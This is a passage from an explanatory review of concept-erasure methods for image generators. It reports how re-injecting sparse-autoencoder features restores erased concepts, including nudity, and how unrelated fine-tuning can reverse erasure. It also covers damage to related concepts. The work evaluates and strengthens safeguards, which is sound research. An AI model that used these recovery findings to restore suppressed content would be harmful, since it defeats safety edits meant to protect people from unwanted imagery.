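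Each test has its own bias. When the original network runs the first ten steps, it settles much of the layout, so the edited network may be able to complete the picture even if it retains little of the concept. In the test with extra noise, the researchers kept whichever of several pictures had the highest CLIP similarity to the concept, which gave the network several chances. But ESD did badly in tests with quite different biases, which makes the finding fairly solid.

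In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined the edited networks with sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a learned list. For each concept, they found features that responded to it less after erasure than in the original network. They added a few dozen of these features back during generation, without changing the weights or the prompt.

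After ESD-x, this brought back bicycles in 100% of the test pictures, cats in 74% and nudity in 71%. Adding random features instead brought back nudity in 6% of the pictures and did not bring back bicycles or cats in any. After ESD-u, the rates were 100% for bicycles, 10% for cats and 48% for nudity. Most styles did not return. After ESD-x, Van Gogh's style appeared in 12% of pictures and Monet's in none.

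The experiment shows that later layers of the edited network could still turn the added features into a picture. Because those features came from the original network, it does not prove that the edited network had stored the concept. Some of the pictures in which the concept was detected had only a texture or a part of it. The reported figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from whichever of two ways of choosing the layers worked better. Failing to bring back a style with these features does not show that the style is gone.

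### Damage to other concepts

An ideal erasure method would remove one concept and leave related concepts unchanged. Lu and colleagues point out that people may disagree about what this means, for example whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also weaken Edvard Munch's, which resembles it. In their tests, methods that came closer to removing a concept affected related concepts more.

*UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark with 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object, measures such damage. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, ESD removed the chosen object in 92% of cases, but a classifier then recognised the other objects in only 56% of the pictures meant to show them. HiRM-S removed the chosen object in 96% of cases, and the classifier recognised the others in 98% of their pictures. When a style was removed, accuracy on the remaining styles was 81% with ESD and 93% with HiRM-S. *CRCE* (2025)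 attributes ESD's side effects to its loss function, which does not account for how the target relates to other concepts.

Erasing several concepts does more damage. When Farashah and colleagues erased one celebrity with TEA, recognition of 100 other celebrities stayed at 89.7%, practically the same as in the original model. When they erased ten, it fell to 82.6%. Lee and colleagues combined HiRM's encoder, edited to remove nudity, with a generator from which another method had erased 50 celebrities. Recognition of the celebrities meant to be kept fell from 88.5% to 79.3%, although the encoder edit did not target faces.

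### Further training

People who download an open model often fine-tune it to draw a particular person, product or style. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that such fine-tuning can weaken or reverse erasure even when the new training pictures are unrelated to the erased concept. The paper proposes measuring "erasure persistence", which is whether a concept stays suppressed after ordinary fine-tuning, alongside robustness and image quality.

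The team explains this by how attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, respond to fine-tuning. Some heads keep producing nearly the same kind of output, while others change a lot. When the team fine-tuned models from which a concept had been erased, the stable heads' outputs ended up closer to the original model's than the other heads' outputs did. An erasure that relies on changing the stable heads is therefore easy to undo. The team's method finds these heads in advance, leaves their weights unchanged and makes the edit elsewhere.

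A much simpler system behaves similarly. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies small networks trained on logical clauses, in which researchers can see where each clause is stored. Erased clauses could return after fine-tuning on unrelated ones. The weights changed almost entirely along the direction of the original erasure, so fine-tuning mainly reversed the edit rather than relearning the clause in a different way. Small logic networks differ greatly from image generators, but the result shows that recovery does not require examples of the erased content.

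Fine-tuning that changes only the generator leaves an edited encoder intact. When Lee and colleagues used HiRM's encoder with a version of Stable Diffusion that others had fine-tuned to make more attractive pictures, the encoder still suppressed the erased concept. Farashah and colleagues did not test whether TEA survives fine-tuning of the encoder itself. TEA takes five seconds to apply, and undoing it may not take much longer.
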